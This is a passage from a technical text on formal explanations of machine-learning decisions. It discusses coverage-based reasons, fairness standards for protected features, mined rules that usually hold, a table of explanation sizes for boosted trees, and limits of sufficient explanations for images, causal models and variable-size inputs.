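If two features always have the same value, reasons that differ only in which of the two they include have the same coverage. Suppose features a and b are always equal and the classifier uses only a. When both are on, {a} and {b} are both reasons, and neither strictly subsumes the other. Cooper and Amgoud's *preferred* explanations keep one reason from each group with the same coverage, but the definition leaves the choice open.

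This matters if a is a protected feature and b is not, because a lender could then choose to report {b}. Cooper and Bousdira therefore distinguish two standards, and leave the choice between them to the application. The first requires at least one coverage-based explanation without a protected feature, while the second requires that every coverage-based explanation lack one. The decision here meets only the first.

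The coverage test can also reveal discrimination that ordinary reasons don't show. In another of their examples, an adoption agency records whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race. Only the last feature is protected. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other.

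When both parents match the child, the only ordinary reason for the decision is that each of them matches, which looks harmless. But if two of these statements are true, the third must be too. Among possible families, the agency's rule is therefore equivalent to "the parents are the same race", and it rejects every mixed-race couple. The protected feature is now sufficient by itself and strictly subsumes the harmless-looking reason.

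Without the coverage test, the harmless-looking reason would remain valid and the decision could appear fair. But the test requires a lot of computation. Cooper and Bousdira place finding a fair explanation of this kind no higher than the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and they acknowledge that this complexity makes their definitions hard to apply.

### Rules that only usually hold

These methods need the constraints in advance. Some constraints follow from how the data are encoded, as with age bands, and others from the law or biology. Yu and colleagues instead searched training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the person is a husband, he is married", and used them to explain several kinds of model. The table gives the average number of features in the shortest explanations for boosted trees.

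| Dataset | Reason, without rules | Reason, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

On average, a rule held for about 99 per cent of new data, but the search produced nearly 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules failed for 1 per cent of people, the average person would break twenty of them. A shorter reason may therefore depend on a false rule. Yu and colleagues' program can try dropping each rule in turn and report the ones a reason relies on, so that a person can check them.

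Images are harder. Neighbouring pixels often match, but rarely by a strict rule, and a few exceptions can make the coverage test useless. If the three pixels in each group of the ten-group example always match, there are 1,024 possible images. Each of the 59,049 reasons for the all-lit image then covers only that image, so they all tie, and a report can keep just one.

Now suppose we allow thirty more images, one for each pixel, in which that pixel is the only one lit in its group and all the other groups are fully lit. Every reason now covers eleven images, which are the all-lit image and the new image for each of its ten pixels. No two reasons cover the same eleven, so none subsumes another and all 59,049 pass the test. The pixels in a group still match in almost every possible image, but coverage depends on whether a rule has exceptions, not on how rare they are.

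Cooper and Bousdira leave statistical correlations to future work. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes dependencies with a causal model, which specifies how some features determine others. In a case study, ignoring the dependencies inflated the number of causes reported for a network's predictions, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. Someone has to supply the causal model, and the experiments covered models with up to 28 nodes, far fewer than the pixels in even a small image.

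When inputs vary in size, an input may have no sufficient reason, even if we consider only real inputs. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, study explanations that select part of a text or a molecule. The word "great" can be a complete positive review, but it also appears in the negative review "not great". So "great" doesn't guarantee a positive label, even when it is the whole review. The researchers found such cases in nine of ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules. With a fixed list of features, by contrast, the full set is always sufficient.
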